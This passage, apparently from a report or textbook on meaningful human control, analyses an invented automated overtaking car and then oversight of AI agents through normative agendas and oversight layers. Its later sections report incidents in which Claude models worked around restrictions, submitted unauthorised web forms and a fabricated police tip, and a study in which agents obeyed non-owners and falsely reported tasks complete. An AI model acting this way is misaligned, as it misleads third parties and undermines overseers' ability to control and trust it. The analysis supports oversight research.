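When a check fails, Owens and colleagues allow engineers to change the design or refine the requirement. The manufacturer of the overtaking car could soften the steering, stop the car from overtaking by itself, or change the requirement.

Softer steering addresses the cause directly. If the motor yields as soon as the driver reaches 3 newton metres, the correction takes 2.3 seconds again and 0.7 seconds remain. The motor does not have to yield instantly, though. The engineers can work out how much delay the requirement allows:

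3.0 − 2.3 − 0.5 = 0.2 seconds

They may want to use some of this allowance, because if the motor suddenly stops resisting, a driver who is pushing hard against it may swing the car into the oncoming lane. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, participants said that being able to override the car easily made them feel more in control, but some complained of abrupt takeovers and the effort of readjusting afterwards. A wheel that resists less may also make it easier to take over by accident.

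Steering assistance that yields more easily to the driver might also make drivers readier to act. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 people who regularly used partial automation. Some owned Ford or Nissan systems, which stay on when the driver makes a small steering adjustment within the lane. Others owned General Motors or Tesla systems, which stop centring the car when the driver does this. They all watched a video of a car passing a pickup whose trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane. Compared with the other owners, those with Ford and Nissan systems were 48 per cent less likely to say that they would stay hands-free, and 29 per cent more likely to say that they would steer to one side.

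The survey recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did, and owners of different makes may differ in other ways. It also concerned whether the automation stays on, which is not quite the same as how strongly it resists. The result is encouraging but does not show that softer steering would reduce the 1.3 seconds the driver needs to notice the drift. If familiarity with the car added more than 0.2 seconds to this, even a motor that yielded at once would no longer be enough.

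Forbidding automated overtaking is an organisational remedy that the product manager can impose through a software update. The car would no longer steer itself past a motorcyclist it had not detected, but it would lose a feature that is convenient for drivers and useful for selling the car. Drivers would have to switch between supervising and steering whenever they overtook, and they might be unsure which they were doing. Respondents to the IIHS survey tended to think their system stayed on and kept helping when they steered, even if it did not. The ban therefore creates a new interaction-level requirement that drivers can tell whether the car is steering when they pull out and when they return to their lane.

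The ban also doesn't fix the car's detection. The car could fail to detect a motorcyclist directly ahead in the same lane and hit them from behind. The time budget for steering doesn't apply to braking, so someone would have to work out another one to determine whether the driver could brake in time.

Changing the requirement appears to be the cheapest remedy. If the manufacturer reduced the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds, the failing car would pass without new parts. But the upward link shows that this would remove the allowance for conditions such as a wet road. The manufacturer would save money, and the motorcyclist, who has no say in the decision, would bear the risk.

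Even this change may take considerable work. Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist warn in *Semantic Decoupling* that a continuous stream of changed requirements can cause major problems in software development. To assess how sensitive a design is to such changes, they use traceability matrices, which are tables showing which parts of the design depend on which requirements. For the car, such a table might show that the test programme and the official's approval both relied on the 0.5-second margin.

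A more respectable change would leave the margin alone and add a limit on how fast the car may move sideways. With the stiff motor, the driver needs 2.9 seconds for the correction and 0.5 seconds to spare, or 3.4 seconds in total. The gap may shrink by 1.5 metres in that time:

highest sideways speed = 1.5 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 0.44 metres per second

The car drifts at 0.5 metres per second, so it would have to drift about an eighth more slowly. This limit works even when the car has not detected a motorcycle, unlike a rule about keeping away from them. But it leaves no allowance for a driver who reacts slowly, and the driver may take longer to notice a slower drift. The car would also spend more time moving into and out of the oncoming lane.

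| Remedy | Time to spare | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softer steering | 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, depending on how fast the motor yields | Accidental takeovers and possible oversteering | Driver and oncoming traffic |
| No automated overtaking | No longer relevant to automated overtaking | Loss of the feature, more switching between supervising and steering | Driver and manufacturer |
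| Smaller required margin | 0.1 seconds | Loss of the allowance for poor conditions | Motorcyclist |
| Slower sideways movement | 0.5 seconds | More time moving between lanes | Driver and oncoming traffic |

The manufacturer should probably forbid automated overtaking first, because it can do so immediately and the failure could kill someone. It can then soften the steering and repeat the tests with drivers who have used the car for at least a month and do not expect it to fail. If enough of them have 0.5 seconds to spare, the product manager will have a reason to permit overtaking again. Otherwise, the ban should stay until the car can detect motorcycles more reliably or give drivers more time.

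## Reaching a verdict on the whole system

The checks on the overtaking car produce findings that have little in common. The driver has 0.1 seconds to spare, the approval official never saw the results about missed motorcycles, nobody knows who reads the written warning, and near misses go unreported. Yet an approval authority has to decide whether the car may go on sale, and a court may have to decide who answers for a crash. Both need a way to judge the whole system from these separate findings.

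### Scoring people with the cascade

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, proposed a way to score the tracing condition, known as an evaluation cascade. Santoni de Sio and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving*, explain how it works. The analyst lists the people who might be in control, whether they drive the car or helped to design it, and scores each of them from 0 to 5 on four aspects:

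- A: exerting operational control, such as steering and braking
- B: being involved in the system's control
- C: being able to understand and use the system
- D: being able to understand one's own moral responsibility for it

For each aspect, the analyst keeps only the highest human score, on the grounds that one fully capable person may be enough. The scores then cascade down the list:

score carried down = the lower of (highest score for this aspect, score carried down from the aspect above)

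The score at D is the result for the whole system. When the method was applied to a car that either a person or software can drive, the scores from A to D were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the final score was 2 out of 5. It was easy to establish who was operating the car, but much less clear that anybody understood its wider effects or their own responsibility for them. The published account attributes the 5 and the 4 to the car's control system, although the method is supposed to use human scores.

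A score can never rise as it passes down, so the final score is the lowest of the four, whatever their order. The order is still useful because it shows where control is lost.

### Three crashes

In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, the same research group (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) judged three real crashes, including the 2016 Tesla crash that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio analysed, by both tracking and tracing. The group gave yes-or-no answers instead of cascade scores, and treated each car and its driver as one system.

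| Crash | The car | The person at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla and lorry, Florida, May 2016 | Did not detect the lorry or brake | No recorded action; died |
| Uber test car and pedestrian, Arizona, March 2018 | Detected the pedestrian 6 seconds ahead and the need to brake 1.3 seconds ahead, but had its emergency braking disabled | Distracted; reacted less than a second before the collision, which killed the pedestrian |
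| Tesla and parked police car, California, May 2018 | Possibly followed unclear road markings | Behaviour unknown; minor injuries |

All three failed on tracking, because a car that is about to hit something should brake or swerve. On tracing, neither the drivers nor the designers met both halves of the condition. The drivers could be expected to know that others might blame them, but research on attention suggests that people cannot monitor a car as closely as these systems required. The designers knew that their cars could not handle every situation, but they did not seem to accept that they might be responsible for the result, and many companies used disclaimers to protect themselves.

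This pattern exposes a flaw in the cascade. Suppose that A and B each score 5, and that an analyst gives the following illustrative scores for the other two aspects:

| Aspect | Driver | Designer | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: understands and can use the system | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D: understands own responsibility | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The cascade gives this system 4 out of 5 because it combines the designer's knowledge with the driver's sense of responsibility. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one person to have both. An analyst can correct this by taking the lower of C and D for each person, then using the highest result. The driver and the designer both get 1, so the system gets 1. The corrected score is never higher than the original, and a large difference between them suggests that knowledge and responsibility lie with different people.

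The crash verdicts also have weaknesses. For the police car, the researchers had to rely on police statements in the media because the official report was still pending. In their summary table, they answer "no" to whether any of the cars tracked the driver's reasons, but in the text they allow that the cars might have done so in some sense. The plain "no" leaves out that doubt. They also accept that an accident does not necessarily mean a loss of control, and that a human driver might have crashed too. A lack of crashes does not show control either, since the car may just have been lucky.

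### Measuring whether a car tracks reasons

Interviews can cover the ordinary journeys that crash reports leave out. In one project, researchers interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta and assessed their accounts against criteria for tracking and tracing. To assess tracking, the researchers compared the car's behaviour with moral reasons, such as obeying traffic rules, and with drivers' reasons at Michon's strategic, tactical and operational levels. If a driver wants a smooth lane change and the car lurches across, the car has failed to track a tactical reason, even if it gets the driver home. Assessing tracing means asking whether drivers understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

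These results show where control is weak, but they can't be combined into a score. A lurching lane change and a driver's mistaken belief about the sensors can't be measured in the same unit, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. George and colleagues think that user interviews support inferring only partial alignment with the principles of meaningful human control, because the questions were not designed to measure it. Drivers also cannot report a danger that neither they nor the car noticed.

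Other researchers have tried to quantify tracking. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a model by Calvert and Mecacci in which an automated car gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. The model includes only influences that its makers could express mathematically. For instance, they left out how society's values affect the amount of risk people accept, because describing that would be a massive task in itself.

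Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car needs ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons, and that tracking has to work in every part of the car's decision-making, from perception to control. The overtaking car already fails at perception.

People's reasons are hard to measure too. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report preliminary work in which drivers' intentions did not always match their behaviour. A car that copied that behaviour might therefore fail to track their intentions.

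A more direct test would follow the counterfactual definition of tracking. Engineers could run the same manoeuvre 100 times with a motorcyclist and 100 times without, and count how often the car moves over. If it moves over in 90 runs with a rider and 10 without, it is responding to the rider. If it moves over in 90 of each, it drives wide whether or not a rider is there, and its good record with riders is not evidence of tracking. The engineers would still have to vary the lighting, the speed and the type of motorcycle, and they could only test for reasons they had thought of.

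Drivers' feelings are weaker evidence. George and colleagues warn that drivers may feel in control when they have little ability to affect the outcome. Suryana proposes that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, a manufacturer could raise drivers' ratings of how responsible they feel by making the car seem more dangerous, without improving their control.

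### A checklist for weapons

For weapons, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, brings together five elements from earlier proposals. They can serve as a checklist, here for a weapon that searches an area for enemy radars:

| Element | Question |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Do the people in charge know how the weapon recognises a radar, and what else nearby gives off a similar signal? |
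| Weaponeering | Is this a suitable weapon for this attack? |
| Context control | Have they limited where and when it can search? |
| Predictability | Can they foresee what it will attack within those limits? |
| Accountability | Did somebody know enough to answer for the result? |

The five elements depend on each other, so an analyst should assess them together. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and those limits together let people predict what the weapon will do. If they cannot predict this, a court may be unable to establish the knowledge or intent needed to convict anyone of a war crime.

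An error in awareness therefore affects the other items on the list. Kwik distinguishes three sources of error: people may not understand the system, may trust it too much, or may not know enough about the surroundings. These need different remedies. Training might help someone who misunderstands the weapon, but even a well-trained commander may not know that a civilian ship with a similar radar has just entered the area.

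Calvert objects that Kwik's framework focuses on the operator and leaves out many other people who can influence a weapon, although he believes Kwik did this deliberately. An analyst can partly fill this gap by also asking the five questions about the people who designed and approved the weapon. That produces more answers, but the checklist has no rule for combining them.

### Four scores and five answers

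Suppose that an analyst scores four people in the overtaking case from 0 to 1, according to how well their knowledge and circumstances equip them for the part that the manufacturer's plan gives them. The product manager scores 0.9, the head of driver training 0.8, the steering engineer 0.9 and the driver, who has to correct a silent failure against a stiff motor, only 0.2. These scores are invented, and they support almost any conclusion:

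| Rule | Calculation | Result | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 4 | 0.70 | One person's strength offsets another's weakness |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.20 | The plan needs everyone, and nobody can stand in for anyone else |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.13 | The scores are independent probabilities, and everyone has to succeed |
| Maximum | Highest score | 0.90 | One capable person is enough |
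| At least one success | 1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8) | 0.998 | The scores are independent probabilities, and any one person can prevent the harm |

The mean suits questions about a group, such as whether a company's staff understand its cars better than they did last year. It is a poor guide to whether a particular car is under control. The manufacturer could raise the mean to 0.77 by adding two more engineers who score 0.9 each, without helping the driver. Averaging also gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 the same value as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and nobody has shown that the two are equal for ratings of this kind.

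Using the minimum requires fewer assumptions about the scores, because the analyst only has to rank people by how well equipped they are. Verhagen and colleagues used it to combine their measures of control over firefighting robots. However, the minimum ignores every score except the worst, so a plan with one weak person looks no better than a plan in which all four are weak.

The product has a clear meaning only if the scores are probabilities. If each person had the stated chance of doing their part, and those chances were independent, everything would go right about 13 per cent of the time. But an impression that someone is "0.9 prepared" is not a probability. Failures are also rarely independent, since one rushed launch date could cause both poor training and a stiff motor.

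The last two rules describe redundancy, where people back each other up. The figure of 0.998 would be reasonable if each of the four could stop the collision alone, but only the driver can act in the three seconds that matter.

An analyst therefore has to decide what the score should measure before choosing a rule. The minimum is the best of these rules for measuring whether people can prevent a collision under the present plan, because the plan fails if the driver does. Tracing requires only one suitable person, so the maximum fits better there, provided that the same person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The product manager may thus be fully answerable for a car that its driver cannot control, which a single combined score would hide.

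### Can a strong designer make up for a helpless driver?

A designer can make up for a weak driver by removing the task the driver cannot perform. If the engineers add a sensor that reliably detects motorcycles, or the product manager forbids automated overtaking, the plan no longer depends on the driver catching this failure. The analyst can then leave the driver's 0.2 out of the calculation for overtaking, but not for other situations where the driver still has to step in.

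If the plan still relies on the driver, the engineer's expertise doesn't help. The engineer may know exactly how long the motor resists and be ready to accept the blame, but that doesn't give the driver another half second. It mainly makes the engineer more responsible for leaving the motor as it is.

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, attribute the crashes to faulty sensors, poor design and testing, and pilots who did not know about the aircraft's new automatic control system. Even if the designers understood this system well, the pilots could hardly be expected to manage it without knowing it was there.

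A strong designer can still close one kind of responsibility gap. Calvert, Johnsen and George use four kinds that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished in 2021. There may be nobody whom others can legitimately blame, people may be unable to explain their actions to each other, or citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public agency. The fourth kind is a gap in "active responsibility", which occurs when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their obligations, or unable or unmotivated to meet them. The overtaking car need not leave a gap in blame, because after a crash investigators could blame the product manager who permitted overtaking despite the test results. It does leave a gap in active responsibility, because the driver cannot do what everybody expects of a driver.

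### Where to draw the line

Control comes in degrees, but an approval authority has to either approve or reject a system. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say the theory does not determine how much control a person needs before it is fair to hold them responsible. The cascade also does not specify whether a score of 2 out of 5 is a fail.

The analyst should set thresholds for things that people can measure rather than for a combined score. With a rule that at least 95 per cent of ordinary drivers must have 0.5 seconds to spare (the percentage is again invented), engineers would know what to test, and a motorcyclist could object that 95 per cent is too low. Hardly anyone could say what a combined score of 0.6 means for a rider. The analyst should also fix each threshold before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose one that the car happens to meet.

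Uncertainty about the scores may matter less than the choice of rule. Suppose that the evidence puts the driver's score somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4:

| Rule | Driver at 0.1 | Driver at 0.2 | Driver at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the car passes on the mean and fails on the other two rules, wherever in this range the driver's score lies. Narrowing the range through more testing would not change the verdict. If the range reached 0.6, though, more testing would be worthwhile, because the minimum could fall on either side of the pass mark.

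Calvert, Johnsen and George cite research in which drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to take control from an automated car. Those drivers chose their own pace, so the times do not carry over to an emergency. But the range is so wide that an analyst learns little from the average driver, which is a reason to report how many drivers fall below the threshold.

The verdict should be "not established" when there is too little evidence for a yes or a no. For example, with softer steering, the overtaking car leaves an average driver 0.7 seconds to spare, but nobody has tested that version with a wide range of drivers who do not expect a failure. An authority should treat that verdict as a no when the system can kill people who never agreed to the risk, because otherwise a manufacturer would do better by not testing.

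### Who should judge, and would they agree?

The manufacturer knows most about the car but has an interest in the verdict. Drivers can describe what supervising it is like, but they may feel more in control than they are. The public may be too hard on drivers. George and colleagues cite a study finding that people blame drivers of partly automated cars for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

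Dividing the work therefore makes sense. Engineers can supply the times and forces, and driver examiners can assess what ordinary drivers can learn. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that 11 Dutch driver examiners said in a discussion that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars. A manufacturer might never have volunteered this. People who bear the risk, such as motorcyclists, should help set the thresholds. An assessor whom the manufacturer cannot dismiss should then combine these contributions.

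Even careful assessors may disagree, and simple agreement rates can be misleading. Suppose that Ada and Ben each judge 20 car models. They both fail 16 and both pass one, Ada fails two that Ben passes, and Ben fails one that Ada passes. They agree on 17 of the 20, or 85 per cent. But Ada fails 18 models and Ben 17, so they would often agree by chance:

chance agreement = (18/20 × 17/20) + (2/20 × 3/20) = 0.78

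Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, shows how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ada and Ben agree much less than their 85 per cent suggests, although kappa can also seem too low when nearly every case gets the same answer.

Assessors would probably agree more about separate findings than about the overall verdict. If they score each finding independently before discussing it, they can tell whether they disagree about a fact, a threshold or the rule for combining results. They also need to use the same levels of description, or they may be judging different things.

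### Writing the verdict down

George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could include evaluations of human control in their safety cases when they apply for approval. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers of automated cars already write them. Waymo (2023), for example, explains how it words the claims in its safety case and assesses whether the case is credible. It also treats the safety decision as a cycle that continues after the first approval.

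A verdict on control can borrow this form, but it has to cover more than the risk of accidents. A car could have an excellent safety record and still leave nobody in a position to answer for the crashes that do happen. Here is a verdict for the version of the overtaking car with the stiff motor, using the invented figures:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car is not under meaningful human control when it overtakes by itself |
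| Conditions of use | Two-way roads; a supervising driver who has received only a written warning; a motorcyclist whom the car has not detected |
| Value level | The rider needs a gap of 1.5 metres, and the uncorrected car leaves 0.6 metres |
| Organisation level | The product manager knew of the missed motorcycles, the approval official did not, and nobody receives reports of near misses |
| Design level | The motor goes on resisting after the driver applies 3 newton metres |
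| Interaction level | The correction takes 2.9 of the 3.0 seconds available, which leaves 0.1 seconds instead of the required 0.5 |
| Weakest link | The driver's time to correct a failure that the car does not announce |
| Who is answerable | The product manager, who knew of the failures and could have forbidden overtaking |
| What would overturn it | Tests in which enough ordinary drivers, after at least a month with a modified car and with no warning of the failure, have 0.5 seconds to spare; or proof that the car reliably detects motorcycles |

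The verdict should apply only to the conditions it is based on. It does not cover motorways, where the car may be under adequate control, or the version with softer steering. It also gives no overall score, because a reader who wants to challenge it needs to know about the 2.9 seconds and the missing reports, which a figure such as 0.20 would leave out.

The weakest link is the finding that most limits control, so it shows what to fix first. Once it is fixed, a different weakness may limit control the most. For example, if softer steering gave drivers enough time, the most serious remaining weakness might be that nobody receives reports of near misses, so the manufacturer could fail to notice when drivers became less attentive.

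The last row matters most to a manufacturer that disagrees, because in it the assessor states in advance what evidence would change the verdict. Such a row is even more important when the verdict is favourable. It might require a new assessment after any software update that affects steering or detection, or after a certain number of sharp corrections by drivers.

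## Analysing AI agents that act through software

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal by planning and carrying out many steps through software, such as sending emails, filling in forms or editing files, with little human involvement. The verdict on the overtaking car depends on the three seconds in which the driver could have corrected the steering, but people may never have such a chance to correct an AI agent. Each step can be trivial and easy to defend while the whole series does harm. The four levels still apply, but the analyst has to examine series of actions as well as single ones. People will exercise most of their control before the agent starts work and after it stops.

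### Why reviewing actions is not enough

Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary secretary agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It processes dozens of items an hour, sorting her messages, drafting routine replies, arranging or declining meetings and passing on whatever needs her attention.

She could approve every item herself, but at 40 items an hour and 30 seconds each (invented figures), this would take 20 minutes of every hour and remove much of the benefit of having an agent. She could check summaries from time to time, but a summary may leave out what she cares about, and she may see a harmful pattern only after the harm has happened.

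For example, the agent might decline a student's request for a meeting because someone else already has the slot. Students tend to ask at short notice, while journalists and collaborators book ahead, so over a week students receive a disproportionate share of the refusals. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to a fellow researcher who asks for it. After half a dozen such emails, confidential work is circulating more widely than the leader would have allowed. She might accept each action individually and still reject the overall result.

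Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which a person sets the conditions for the agent's work before it begins. These conditions specify when the agent must involve people, who can still intervene at other points during the work. The idea draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervision, in which a supervisor plans a task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. As machines do more by themselves, monitoring becomes less practical, so control depends more on planning, teaching and learning.

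Managers delegate to people in a similar way, but employees absorb an organisation's values from their colleagues, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. Neither is reliable with an agent, so somebody has to write the values down.

### The normative agenda

The person who delegates, known as the principal, writes these conditions in a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, shown here with possible entries for the secretary agent:

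| Content | What it settles | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first | Answer routine messages promptly, but protect time for supervision |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | May decline unsolicited media requests; may not send unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations | Reasons to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Students depend on regular meetings |
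| Escalation triggers | When to hand back to a person | Before declining a third student in one week |

The agenda includes considerations because nobody can list every exception to a rule. For instance, the agent may normally decline a journalist's request, but not if the journalist is one of the leader's long-standing collaborators. The leader doesn't have to invent every entry, since many come with her roles, such as her institution's rules on confidentiality. The agenda is thus a way to make an agent track distal reasons.

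An agenda needs a mechanism to control an agent. Developers can train the agent to respond to the agenda, build limits into the agent's decision-making, or restrict the agent from outside, for example with software that blocks certain attachments or alerts a person.

The principal then repeats three phases:

1. Specification: She writes the agenda, and may try out a draft on simulated correspondence before the agent handles real messages.
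2. Action: The agent works within the agenda and hands back to her when a trigger applies.
3. Inspection: She reads the records, looks for patterns and revises the agenda.

The leader can also learn what she wants by inspecting the agent. She may not think to write down that students matter more than journalists until she sees how many students the agent has turned away. For the cycle to work, the software has to represent reasons as well as rules, keep records that a person has time to read, and let her change one entry without retraining the whole agent.

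### One failure at four levels

Suppose that in one week the agent receives 20 meeting requests from students and 40 from other people. It declines 12 of the students' requests (60 per cent) and 8 of the others (20 per cent).

At the interaction level, each student receives a polite refusal with a true explanation, so no single exchange looks wrong. At the design level, the agent gives each slot to whoever asked first, which favours people who plan far ahead. At the organisation level, nobody has set aside time to read the records, and the students don't know whom to ask for a review. At the value level, the leader has a duty to supervise her students, but supervision isn't on her agenda yet.

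An analyst who checked the messages one by one would probably approve all 12 refusals. The difference between the two rates over the week is the observable that reveals the failure. Once somebody has thought of this observable, software can monitor it. The trigger in the table would have alerted the leader after two refusals instead of 12. Reviewing patterns therefore comes too late mainly when nobody has specified in advance which patterns matter. Baum and colleagues allow for specifying them, since their triggers can include signs of drift across many actions.

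The same 12 refusals could result from any of four failures:

| Failure | What happened | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never mentioned supervision in the agenda | The leader |
| Translation | She did, but the software turned it into a rule that covers only messages marked "urgent" | The provider of the agent |
| Compliance | The software represented her instruction correctly, but the agent declined the students anyway | The provider |
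| Inspection | The records showed the pattern, but she didn't read them; or they were unreadable | The leader in the first case, the provider in the second |

To tell these apart, the analyst can first compare the agenda as it stood that week with the instructions that reached the agent. If both are sound, the analyst can then replay the same requests several times, with and without the entry about students. An agent that declines as many students either way is not tracking the leader's reason, however well she wrote it down. Finally, the analyst checks whether anyone opened the records and whether they could have found the pattern there.

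### Who has to answer

Baum and colleagues hold the principal to "strict moral answerability", a concept from Kiener's earlier work. Someone answerable for a harm owes an explanation and justification to those entitled to demand them, such as the students or a collaborator whose manuscript leaked. Answerability is strict because it doesn't depend on fault. The leader might reply that the agent was right to decline, that she could not reasonably have foreseen the gap in her agenda, or that the harm lay outside her role. She can be blamed only if she has no adequate reply.

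The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. A leader who could not have foreseen a particular leak had no such opportunity. Kiener answers that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. Writing and revising the agenda is how she takes those precautions, so she is still answerable.

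If the software also failed, the provider is answerable too. Baum and colleagues do not divide responsibility into shares, so the leader and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

This ensures that somebody owes an explanation, but it is weaker than the tracing condition, because a principal can owe an explanation for an agent she doesn't understand. It also doesn't settle who pays compensation, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate question. The theory so far covers only a single human principal, not agents that negotiate with each other or institutions that act as principals.

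### The task layer and the oversight layer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, pay more attention to the people and organisations that carry out oversight. Their framework puts the work in a task layer and the monitoring of that work in an oversight layer. In their hospital example, the task layer includes software that marks suspected bleeding on brain scans and the radiologists who use it. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for changes in the software's performance.

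The oversight layer may need three parts. Real-time overseers correct single outputs. Systemic overseers deal with recurring problems, for instance by having the software retrained. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. In each part, people monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene.

These layers separate activities rather than sets of observables, so they are not levels of abstraction. An analyst could describe either layer at all four levels. One person can have a role in both layers, as the research leader does when she uses the secretary agent and inspects its records.

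The framework includes a template for specifying who monitors, how often, and with what information and authority. Filling it in for the secretary agent would show that the leader is the only overseer and has no time set aside for monitoring. Baum and colleagues recognise that a principal without support will fail in practice, but they leave institutions to provide that support. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found that having two official overseers risked making responsibility diffuse.

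However, the template requires a statement of the goals of oversight without explaining how a principal should derive them from her roles and values, and it barely addresses what the leader owes a student who asks for an explanation. The normative agenda is strong on both points. Gaube and colleagues concentrate on real-time oversight and accept that it may be infeasible when several models or agents interact. They suggest that such systems may also need guardrails before deployment.

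The two frameworks fit together well, since the agenda supplies the standards and the template assigns people to apply them. Baum, Langer and Laux worked on both, however, so the fit doesn't independently confirm either. Gaube and colleagues tried their template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found it useful for identifying responsibilities and risks, but this doesn't establish that it prevents harm.

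### When instructions and behaviour came apart

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact", though some involved websites run by American government agencies.

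Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an incident from 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying that it might have information about a case. The message was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks later.

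The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave none.

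This looks partly like a specification failure, because the list of prohibitions had a gap. Adding forms to the list would close it but would not explain to the model why it should not invent evidence in a murder case. An agenda could include the reason, such as a duty not to mislead people outside the test. A capable agent should arguably not need to be told this, so the model's training is also at fault. Inspection failed too, since the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

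In another case, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. If its instructions told it to stop, this was a compliance failure. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot otherwise complete a task. This is a serious problem for escalation triggers, which work only if an agent treats a limit as a reason to stop and ask. The most important limits therefore need to be enforced from outside the agent.

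Anthropic used both approaches. Fortune reports that it began changing how it trains its models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) adds that it cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic had both built the models and set them to work, so it could not pass responsibility to a separate provider. A few cases like these prove that behaviour can depart from instructions or from their purpose, but they do not establish how often it does.

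### How much evidence there is

The case for anticipatory oversight rests mostly on argument. The secretary agent is a hypothetical example, and Baum and colleagues do not test whether writing agendas helps people control their agents. They also leave open how people would write agendas in practice and how many records an inspector could read before losing vigilance.

There is more evidence for the problem than for the solution. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Claude found products that staff wanted, but it also repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month, the shop had lost money. The losses were trivial, but they accumulated over many transactions, much as the refusals did in the secretary example.

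Baum and colleagues also cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make working agents fail. The study listed 11 kinds of failure, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners and agents that reported a task as complete when the computer's records showed it was not. An inspector should therefore compare an agent's account of its work with records that the agent did not write.

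Good records do not by themselves let anyone stop or correct an agent. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers, and recorded which controls each document clearly described:

| Control | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| A pause for checking before an important action | 6 |
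| A check by someone or something independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 |

One person did most of the coding, and the researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the counts do not measure how common these controls are. Developers may also have controls they did not describe. But the results suggest that an analyst should keep investigating after finding a detailed log.

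When deciding where to intervene, the principal can also consider whether a mistake could be repaired. The research leader can offer a student another meeting, but she cannot recall a manuscript that someone has already read. So it makes sense for her to approve every manuscript before it leaves the group, and to rely on triggers and later inspection for most meetings. This keeps some of the advantages of reviewing single actions without making her review them all.

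Baum and colleagues take a stricter view of high-risk agents. They think people should postpone using such an agent if it needs anticipatory oversight that current software cannot support. The principle seems right, but evidence about what current software can support is still limited and may soon be out of date.

### Article 14 and AI agents

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Readable records help overseers detect anomalies, while escalation triggers and changes to the agenda help them intervene.

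Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical, objecting that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse it. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated the event that should trigger it. It also cannot undo an irreversible action, so stopping the secretary agent would not bring back the manuscripts.

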